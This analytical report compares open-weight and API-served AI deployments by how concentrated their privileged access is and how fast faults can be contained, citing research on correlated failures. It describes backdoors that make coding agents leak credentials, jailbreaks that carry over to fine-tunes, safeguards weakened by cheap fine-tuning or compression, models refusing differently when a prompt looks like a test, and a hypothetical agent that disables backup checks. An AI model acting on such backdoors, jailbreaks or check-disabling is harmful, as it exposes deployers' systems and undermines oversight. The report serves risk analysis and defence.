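# Open-weight and API-served AI models: how each concentrates privileged access, and how fast each can be corrected

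## What open-weight and API deployment are, and who can stop a running copy

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consist mostly of weights, which are learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some of the largest models have a trillion or more. Whoever has the weights can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. With other models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, the weights stay with the developer and its cloud partners. Customers send requests and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, so these models are called API-served, or "closed".

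The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI with nominees from over 30 countries, considers it inaccurate to call most open-weight models "open source", as people often do, because their developers withhold the training code and data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in capability.

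Companies now use both kinds of model as agents. An agent is a model plus software that connects it to tools. The software gives the model a task, the model outputs an action such as a shell command, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends.

In an invented example, 400 firms each use a coding agent to maintain their online shops and payment systems, and all the agents run on the same model. To repair a live system, an agent needs production credentials, which are the keys and passwords for the systems customers use. The firms are deployers, meaning organisations that use a model in their own systems. Each has given its agent a privileged foothold, which is access to something sensitive.

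Now suppose the model has a bad disposition, a stable tendency to switch off any safety check that blocks a repair when the agent has the rights to do so. For months this hardly matters, because the checks rarely fail. Then a popular software library changes, and the same backup check starts to fail at every firm that uses the library. Within a day, agents all over the economy are changing live databases that have no backup.

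Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that systems fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of the 400 firms' agents has a 1 per cent chance of such a failure in a given week. If the agents fail independently, about four fail in a typical week, and the chance that 20 or more fail is below one in ten million. If all 400 share both the disposition and the trigger, they all fail together in one week out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. The average is four a week in both cases, but 400 firms in trouble at the same time cannot all hire outside specialists and rely on suppliers who are still working, as four firms could. Real cases will lie between these extremes, since firms give their agents different instructions and rights.

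How much harm such a fault can do depends on how much privileged access is behind it and how soon people can correct it. Both may differ between open-weight and API deployment. Concentration should be measured by access, because a model with a million casual users may matter less than one with administrator rights at 400 firms. Correction includes both containment, when the faulty model can no longer use a foothold, and service recovery, when the deployer's application works again on a sound model. A firm that cancels its agent's keys has achieved containment but may wait a good while for service recovery.

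### Monoculture, from operating systems to models

The worry that many machines will share one flaw is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made this case against Microsoft Windows, which by the figures they cite accounted for 94 per cent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. The danger they described was a cascade, in which an attack spreads from one machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly this way because their writers hardly had to guess how the next machine would be set up.

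The most durable point in that report is that redundancy and diversity protect against different kinds of failure. Redundancy, such as a backup generator or a second database server, protects against random faults. It does little against a flaw that every copy shares, since an attack that can reach one copy can also reach the spare. Protecting against shared flaws requires diversity, meaning different systems with different flaws. The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s, so the report's verdict on Windows deserves some caution, but the point about redundancy doesn't depend on that verdict.

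A shared disposition in an AI model is in one respect worse than a worm. Defenders can block a worm as it spreads, but the disposition is already present at all 400 firms and needs only a common trigger.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended the argument from software to decisions and found that sameness can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

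Why would a less accurate private list ever be worth having? Let σ be the ranking that the first firm used and π an independent ranking of equal accuracy, and write π₁ for the true value of the candidate whom π puts first, π₂ for the one it puts second. If the firm that chooses second also uses σ, it always gets σ's second choice. If it uses π, it gets π's first choice whenever the two lists disagree at the top, and π's second choice otherwise. Its expected gain from independence works out as

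E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}]

where the last factor is 1 if the lists disagree at the top and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive so long as a list's first choice is still better on average than its second in the cases of disagreement. Kleinberg and Raghavan add one more condition, that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a noisier list. They then prove that for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm which each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, although the two would hire better people in total if both kept their own evaluators.

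This result only partly carries over to coding agents. The loss in the theorem arises because the firms compete for the same candidates, and firms that repair their own databases have no similar competition. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on it for one class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. The incentive does carry over, because each firm has good reason to pick the best model it can get, and no firm bears the harm its choice does by making everyone more alike.

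With general-purpose models, the argument returned to something like its 2003 form. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because only a few well-resourced developers can afford to train leading models, many agents will probably run on a few similar ones and share their failure modes and security holes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies Geer's point about redundancy to agents that check one another. If an agent and its checker run on the same base model, one odd input can mislead both, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem across the economy, where a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. They add that fixes after deployment are hard to make because they disrupt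 operations.

Incidents that would test the argument are harder to find. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes one from March 2026, when Amazon had several storefront failures within days. The company had recently required most of its engineers to use its in-house coding agent, Kiro, and internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes. Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. It had just cut a large part of its corporate staff, which could also explain the failures. The incident also involved only one agent at one firm. It makes the 400-firm case easier to picture but does not show how likely that case is.

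### Five arrangements and their levers

A model's host is whoever owns or rents the computers it runs on. The host may be the developer, a cloud company or the deployer, so knowing that a model is "open" or "closed" isn't enough to tell who can stop a given copy. The table separates five arrangements. Its columns are actions someone might want to take once an agent starts to misbehave: change the weights, by retraining the model or swapping in another version; change the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or the standing instructions in its prompt; refuse the agent's requests, so that it produces nothing more; read the logs, to find out what it did; and revoke the credentials it uses to reach other systems.

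| Arrangement | Change the weights | Change filters and instructions | Refuse requests | Read the logs | Revoke the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer; deployer for its own instructions | Developer | Developer; deployer for its own traffic | Deployer |
| Closed model sold through a cloud company | Developer, once the cloud company installs the new version | Developer and cloud company; deployer for its own instructions | Cloud company; developer by contract | Cloud company and deployer; developer if the contract allows | Deployer; cloud company if it runs the accounts |
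| Open weights run by a commercial host | Host; deployer if it supplies its own version | Host and deployer | Host | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Open weights run by the deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Derivative inside another firm's product | Product's maker | Product's maker; customer for its own instructions | Product's maker and its host | Product's maker and its host; customer in part | Customer; product's maker for any keys it holds |

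In nearly every cell, the lever belongs to whoever controls the machine or account it acts on. Contracts can change the details, but they can't let a developer shut off a model on a computer the developer has no connection to.

**The developer's own API.** The developer has a central channel, meaning it can change, restrict or stop the model for every customer at once. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with open weights, noting that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix universally. A mistaken update or a forced shutdown also reaches every customer at once, as customers learned from the June 2026 suspension of the Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The tuned version stays on the developer's servers, so the central channel still covers it.

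The developer usually can't revoke the agent's credentials, because the deployer's systems issued them. They stay valid after the developer cuts off the model. If the agent started a script an hour before the cutoff, the script keeps running with whatever rights it has. Removing the agent's remaining access is a separate task from stopping the model, and people at a different company often have to do it.

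When a closed model is sold through a cloud company, as with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, control is still central, but the developer and the cloud company share it. To correct the weights, the developer has to produce a new version and the cloud company has to install it. The cloud company can stop the model alone. Detecting faults may be the weak point. If the contract keeps customers' logs with the cloud company, a developer that notices an odd pattern in its own traffic can't check whether the same thing is happening there. However, the cloud company often runs the deployer's databases and user accounts as well, so it may be able to suspend the account the agent is using.

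**Open weights run by a commercial host.** Many people use an open-weight model through a company they pay, and that company can shut down the copy it runs. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes a market in which American firms such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models on American chips. In November 2026, at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock service, offered DeepSeek's latest model. The paper treats this as a problem for American competitiveness, but it is fairly good news for someone who needs to stop a faulty model, because there are known companies to contact, with staff, contracts and a legal address.

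Each host, though, can stop the model only for its own customers. Stopping DeepSeek's model on all 16 hosts takes 16 decisions, and a deployer whose host has stopped can move to one that hasn't, or download the weights. The developer has some influence over the large hosts through its licence. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and exceed $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it. This gives Moonshot commercial leverage, which it would have to enforce through legal rather than technical means.

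It can be unclear whether a model is the host's or the deployer's. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it runs them on a US service provider's infrastructure. One of the models handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb guests and hosts. Airbnb presumably decides what the weights are, since it customised the models, and the provider could turn off the machines because it owns them. Alibaba can't change the weights Airbnb uses or turn off the machines.

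**When the deployer runs open weights**, it holds all five levers. This gives a single competent firm the most control anyone can have, because it can freeze a version that works, read every log line, retrain the model to fix a fault and shut it down without asking anybody. If 400 firms each run a copy, fixing or stopping all of them takes 400 separate decisions. The developer can publish a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it can't guarantee that users will adopt it, and it can't recall the copies already released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, from which most people download weights, can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect a copy on a company's own disk.

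People outside an organization may also not know that it is running a copy. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had paid nothing to a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so records of payments to developers would not have revealed their use. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. A developer that needed to warn users like these would have no list of them to contact.

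Open weights let a deployer train out a fault, but they also let other people train out the safeguards. Bot Mutiny relays an estimate from the same investigation that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese developer Zhipu from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

### Composer 2, an open model inside a closed product

A derivative is a model made by modifying another model's weights. When a firm builds a derivative into its own product, the customer may not know which model the product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), in their joint report, treat this as the main difference from the Huawei equipment that American carriers had to remove from their networks. A radio stays where the carrier installed it, whereas people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products.

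Their best-documented case is Composer 2, the coding model in Cursor, a programming tool from the American company Anysphere. The launch post of 19 March 2026 gave prices and benchmark scores and called the model "frontier-level", but it did not mention where the model came from, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* notes. An independent developer worked that out. The next day Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a public post, which Willison (2026) quotes, and confirmed that Composer 2 was built on its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through a platform run by the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

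Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how extensively the company modified Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at any one time. Cursor first continued the model's basic training on a large body of text that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on Cursor's own benchmark, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands and search the web, so on a developer's machine it can use whatever access the developer has.

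During training, the model also developed habits that the engineers had not asked for. It began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it relied on the terminal and neglected its other tools. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. This is a small, harmless example of a downstream firm correcting behaviour in weights it did not originally train, though the firm corrects only the behaviour it notices.

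Cursor can stop Composer 2 for all its users at once. The underlying model is open-weight, but Cursor serves Composer 2 through a central channel much like that of a closed developer. The technical report gives an idea of how fast new weights can move when one party runs the whole system. After every training step, Cursor's machines uploaded only the differences from the previous version, a few gigabytes for a model of a trillion weights, and computing clusters in the United States and Europe rebuilt the new model from them. The software could swap weights while the agent was halfway through a task. Cursor used this system for training, but a recall would need little more infrastructure, though deciding what to ship and testing it would take longer than moving the weights.

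Fireworks AI can also stop the model, at least for the part of the work it hosts. Cursor says Fireworks ran the model during reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's post suggests that Fireworks may also serve the finished product. Moonshot has the least control of the three. It can end a partnership or write stricter terms for its next model, but it can't recall Kimi K2.5.

Cursor may also be able to block an agent's internet access without changing the model. Its Cloud Agents run on Cursor's machines instead of the customer's, using the same computing platform on which Cursor trained Composer 2. In the training environments, all internet traffic passed through a gateway that enforced rules on requests and stripped out sensitive headers. If the commercial agents run behind a similar gateway, Cursor could use it to cut them off. A customer who runs the agent on a laptop doesn't have this protection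 and has to cancel the keys.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a warning about a base model may not reach the firms it affects. If researchers had reported a dangerous disposition in Kimi K2.5 in the days before Composer 2 was disclosed to be built on it, a firm using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think the report concerned it. Later versions may have the same fault, since Composer 2.5 came from the same recipe and the same Kimi weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can trace such faults. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, writes that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. If it does, its customers will get a different base model through the same channel, whether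 or not they knew about the old one.

### Resellers and the model that isn't there

Everything so far assumes that the company answering requests is running the model it names. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 or Gemini, usually to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. The reseller uses, or claims to use, its own account with the developer and doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition excludes Azure OpenAI and routing services that disclose their routes.

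In papers from two major 2024 conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow service. By tracing the services' addresses through public code, they identified 17 shadow services and 187 papers that had relied on them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

They then audited three popular services in depth. On MedQA, a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through all three resellers. To identify which models were answering, they used fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a customer sends requests), 11 failed the fingerprinting test and another three deviated substantially from the official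 model. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and a poor score could also come from an unstable service, so Zhang and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with substitution and draw no conclusion about the operators' intentions. Their sample is academic, and it can't show how many firms run privileged agents through resellers.

When a deployer buys access through a reseller, the controls in the table no longer work reliably. The developer can see the reseller's account but not the firms that buy from it. If the developer finds a fault and suspends the model, the deployer may read that the model is off while its own agent keeps working, because the reseller may have been serving a different model all along, perhaps an open-weight one that the developer can't stop. Testing the endpoint once wouldn't rule this out, because the reseller can change the model behind it the next day.

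## How copies and fine-tuned versions of one model share behaviour

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

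A model's weights and the text it is given determine the probability of each token. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that anyone can reproduce these probabilities exactly by feeding the model a given reply and reading them off. Two copies of the same weights, given the same input, therefore have the same distribution of outputs, apart from small rounding differences between chips, even if one copy is on the developer's servers and the other is in a shop's back office.

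The copies can still act differently. The software usually samples tokens, picking them at random according to their probabilities, so the same agent may take a risky action on one run and not on the next. Agents at different firms also rarely get the same input, because each has its own instructions, tools and files. Their permissions can differ too, and an agent without the right to change a live database can't damage it.

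Even the framing of a prompt can affect whether a model refuses it. The 2026 paper *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* compared how five models responded to harmful requests that looked like part of a safety test and to the same kind of request in what looked like real use. Four of the models refused more often in apparent real use, while the fifth, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused more often in apparent tests. The result of testing one copy of a model therefore applies to every copy, but only for the kind of prompt used in the test.

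To fail together, copies with a shared disposition also need a common trigger, such as the library update in the example of the 400 firms. Suppose the trigger reaches a given firm in a given week with probability t, and an agent that meets it does damage with probability s. Each agent's weekly chance of failure is then ts. If the triggers reach the firms independently, the failures are independent too, although every agent has the same fault. If a single event triggers all of them, the correlation between any two agents' failures is

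s(1 − t) / (1 − ts)

In the earlier example, t was 1 per cent and s was 100 per cent, so the correlation was 1. If differences in instructions, rights and luck reduce s to 20 per cent, the correlation falls to about 0.2, and about 80 of the 400 firms fail in the week of the trigger. That is still a hundred times the weekly average of 0.8. Sampling also protects less than it seems to, because agents retry. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of the damaging action, an agent that makes ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of taking that action at least once.

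### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Many firms will run fine-tuned versions of a model, their own or someone else's, rather than exact copies. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so much of the base model should remain. Ogawa and colleagues tested this in 25 small family trees of models. Fine-tuned models inherited their parent's fit to the parent's training data. With those training examples, the researchers could identify a model's true parent 74 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent or less by chance.

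Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether weaknesses also carry over, using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. For 100 harmful requests, they prepared jailbreaks on the base model, without access to the target fine-tune, and counted a success only if the same prompt worked on both.

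The researchers' best method had an average success rate across a base model's five fine-tunes that ranged from 62.6 per cent for Llama 2 13B to 89.0 per cent for DeepSeek 7B. An older method, which prepared its prompts on Llama 2 7B and a close relative, worked 40.2 per cent of the time on fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and at most 21.8 per cent on fine-tunes of the other bases. The weaknesses also carried over to versions made in other ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer, lowered success by 5 to 13 points. Storing the weights at lower precision changed it by no more than 6 points.

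These figures are probably higher than one should expect from an accident. The method used four sibling fine-tunes to find prompts that would carry over to the fifth, whereas nobody designs a library update for that purpose. The fine-tuning was also light, with a single pass over each dataset. Prompts prepared on the wrong base often worked too, at rates above 60 per cent for many pairs of models, so some of the apparent inheritance is a more general similarity between models.

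For an insurer, the question is whether shared faults turn into correlated losses. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, wrote from two insurance companies, Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of four classification tasks: two on financial sentiment, one on emotions in tweets and one on news topics. They then asked whether a base that does badly on one task also does badly on another. For two fine-tunes f₁ and f₂ of a base F, with test sets Z₁ and Z₂, they defined

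Π = Corr( E(f₁(F), Z₁), E(f₂(F), Z₂) )

where E is the average error rate and F varies over the eight bases. Error rates on the sentiment and emotion tasks rose and fell together as the base changed, while those on news topics followed less closely. Image models showed a similar pattern.

The result means only that a good base tends to give good fine-tunes. Two fine-tunes could have a Π of 1 and never make a mistake at the same moment, since they do different tasks on different data. Each correlation for the language models also rests on only eight bases. Li and colleagues compared errors on the same inputs, but between different bases. Assessing the 400-firm case would require testing many fine-tunes of one base on the same input. Tan's experiment comes closer, but it covers deliberate attacks, not ordinary mistakes.

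### Drift removes safeguards too

Fine-tuning can dilute a base model's faults, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards, even when the training data is harmless. Varied derivatives are therefore not necessarily safer than identical copies. In one experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks that had never worked on a model succeeded 83 per cent of the time after it was fine-tuned on 100 random harmless examples. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training reduced this only to 54 per cent.

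Tan's fine-tunes, by contrast, still refused almost all plainly worded harmful requests. So the loss of safeguards isn't inevitable, and presumably depends on the training settings and how robust the safeguards were to begin with. Tan's results show that a derivative can keep its safeguards against plain requests and still have the base model's weaknesses.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two changes in behaviour, made by editing the weights of five models, survived further training. One edit made the models refuse less, and the other made their answers shorter. The first edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Training on a general set of example answers, of which only about one in a thousand was a refusal, raised the rate to 61 per cent, while RLHF on different data left it at 7 per cent.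 The general set had no comparable examples to counter the brevity edit. After training on it, three of the five models kept the edit's full effect, and the other two lost most or all of it.

Glass and colleagues conclude that a disposition's survival depends on how strongly the new training opposes it. They also found that the training restored only 0.4 per cent of the original edit on average, even where the behaviour had largely returned. Checking whether a fault is gone therefore requires testing the derivative's behaviour, because comparing its weights with its parent's is not reliable.

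Published derivatives of one model can differ widely in safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) scored public versions of Llama 3.2 1B against Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The fine-tunes ranged from 6 points better to 14 points worse on general safety tests, and from 16 points better to 30 worse on tests of whether a model assists cyberattacks. Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these figures aren't estimates for the typical download. Their averages also include the raw model from before Meta's instruction tuning. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points on general safety and less than 1 on cyberattacks, so the average is a poor guide to any particular derivative.

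Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of a base model doesn't transfer to its derivatives. This seems right when the evaluation finds no problems, since the derivative may have lost the safeguard that the evaluators saw working. It is less convincing when the evaluation finds a weakness, because Tan's experiments give the owner of a fine-tuned version good reason to assume it has the same weakness until a test shows otherwise.

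### Hidden triggers and learned misbehaviour

A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular input, deliberately trained into a model. It is a useful test case because researchers know exactly what they put in and can measure how much is left after further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into three coding models, so that a certain comment in a file made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then turned the models into coding agents as an unsuspecting developer would, first by training them on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning. Cursor built Composer 2 through a similar, much larger process.

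| Model | Before the developer's training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the trigger worked. The first stage of training removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues offer no settled explanation for small rises in some runs. When they prepared the backdoor to withstand further training, the trigger still worked in 76 per cent of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model at the end. This model solved as many ordinary programming tasks as the version with the weaker backdoor, so the developer could not have detected the difference from its test scores.

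Other experiments also found that backdoors can survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In a small Llama model, training on clean data cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 87 to 4 per cent, but a hardened backdoor still worked every time. Developers often mix old examples into new training data so that a model keeps its earlier skills. In one test, this raised a hardened backdoor's success rate from 67 per cent back to 100. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after training on an unrelated task, and the model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 points of a clean model's.

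A backdoor weakened by fine-tuning still matters if an attacker can supply the trigger that all the versions share. Suppose all 400 firms run separately fine-tuned versions of a backdoored model, and each version has a 20 per cent chance of responding to the trigger. An attacker who put the trigger in a comment in a software library they all use could expect to get credentials from about 80 of them.

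Misbehaviour that a model picks up by accident looks less stable. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The fault arises in the fine-tuned version, and the parent model need not have it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it appears late in training, after the model has nearly finished learning the task. Stopping earlier avoided it and kept 93 per cent of the task performance on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that further training could repeatedly remove and restore the misbehaviour, and that the results depended heavily on superficial features of the data. A fault this sensitive to training data is unlikely to remain unchanged through many firms' fine-tuning, though firms that use the same data and recipe might each produce it independently.

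### Merging and compression

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by simple averaging. If θ₀ is the base and two fine-tunes have changed it by τ_A and τ_B, an equal merge gives

θ = θ₀ + ½τ_A + ½τ_B

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base in full and each fine-tune's changes at half strength. This suggests that merging should preserve what the models inherited better than what they learned separately, but the merged model's behaviour doesn't follow the arithmetic closely. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 1B, one trained to grade how harmful a request is and the other to refuse harmful requests. Refusal overwrote recognition instead of balancing with it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging can pass on or amplify a parent's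 security holes, and that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parents had.

Compression, or quantisation, stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested compressed copies of six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In the lighter formats, with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, refusal rates moved by less than 3 points. In two popular 4-bit formats, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of 11 copies. The measured quality of those seven copies' answers held steady or improved, so a firm that checked only answer quality would have approved them.

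Tan's jailbreaks worked almost as well on compressed models as on the originals. The two studies used different compression formats, so they don't prove that a single copy would both keep its parent's weaknesses and lose its safeguards, but they don't rule it out. Compression may also add little variety, because people often download a ready-made compressed file, and everyone who downloads the same file has identical weights.

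### Versions, tuning and filters behind an API

Customers of an API-served model don't all use the same weights, because a provider usually keeps several versions running. Some customers pin a version, which stays the same until they switch or the provider retires it. Others use a general name, which the provider points at whichever version is current. A provider can also put several models behind one product name and route easy requests to a cheaper one, so a single firm may use two sets of weights within an hour without knowing it.

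This variety helps only if the versions have different faults. Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, tried five styles of conversation on twelve models to see which led each one into harmful answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models had nearly identical profiles, with correlations above 0.9 for most combinations of style and subject. These versions are now old, and a similar profile doesn't mean that the same request draws a harmful answer from each. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them, although with so few generations to compare, the difference wasn't statistically significant. If newer models follow the same pattern, a customer who pins last year's version may avoid a fault introduced this year but will still have most of the older ones.

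Customer fine-tuning causes drift in API-served models, as it does in open-weight ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 7B both lost much of their resistance to attacks within a few steps of training on ordinary instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o mini tuned on a harmless dataset produced threats and sexual insults that the original did not. The provider still serves such versions centrally, so it can at least test them.

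The provider's filters and standing instructions make customers' models behave more alike, even when some customers use old or fine-tuned versions. A mistaken change to a filter, such as one that blocks the command for checking a backup, could make agents on every version fail in the same hour. This is an inference from how the services work, and the size of the effect is unknown.

### Which population drifts apart more

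Open-weight deployments probably come to differ from one another more than API deployments do, because anyone can fine-tune, merge or compress the weights, and no one can make a firm give up an old version. An API provider offers fewer ways to modify its models and can retire old versions. API deployments are therefore likely to be more uniform at any given moment. But each open-weight copy is likely to be more stable over time, because it changes only when its owner changes it.

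The measurements support parts of this but don't settle the comparison. Han and Takahashi found that safety scores varied widely among open derivatives, while Nihal and colleagues found that Gemini versions had closely similar patterns of weakness, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Neither study counted how many firms run each version or what access it has. If most firms with privileged agents run a popular open model unchanged, perhaps through one of the 16 hosts that serve DeepSeek's, their agents are as uniform as those of any provider's customers.

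The number of failures can depend heavily on which versions firms run. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 400 firms run an unchanged open model that always acts on a certain trigger, while the other 300 run fine-tuned versions that act on it 20 per cent of the time. The trigger then causes about 160 failures. If all 400 firms used an API instead, and 100 of them had pinned an older version without the fault, there would be 300 failures, or 400 if the older version had the fault too.

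Now suppose that a safeguard in the base model stops the action in most cases, so that unchanged copies take it 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that fine-tuning weakens the safeguard, so that fine-tuned copies take the action 30 per cent of the time. With the same mix of open-weight firms, about 95 would fail. If all 400 had kept the original weights, about 20 would fail.

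## How alike models from different developers are

Suppose half of the 400 firms switched to a model from another developer. How much safer they would be as a group depends on how often the two models go wrong together. Say that when a common trigger arrives, any given model has a 10 per cent chance of reacting badly, and every agent running on it then does damage. If all the firms use one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 400 fail. If they split evenly between two models, the chance that all 400 fail is

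0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures. With a ρ of 0, this comes to 1 per cent, and there is an 18 per cent chance that 200 firms fail. With a ρ of 0.5, the figures are 5.5 and 9 per cent. With a ρ of 1, the second model gives no protection at all. The average is 40 failures per trigger in every case.

The comparison between open-weight and API deployment therefore depends partly on ρ. If all strong models fail alike, a trigger would do about as much harm to firms spread over a dozen open models as to firms that all use one API. The two arrangements would then differ mainly in how fast people can correct them. Most of the evidence on ρ is indirect and comes from tests where different models make the same mistakes and from attacks that work on several models.

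### Shared mistakes on tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

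Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained very little.

The factors that make two models alike differed between the leaderboards. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two average ones. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. The same increase in accuracy added about 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2.

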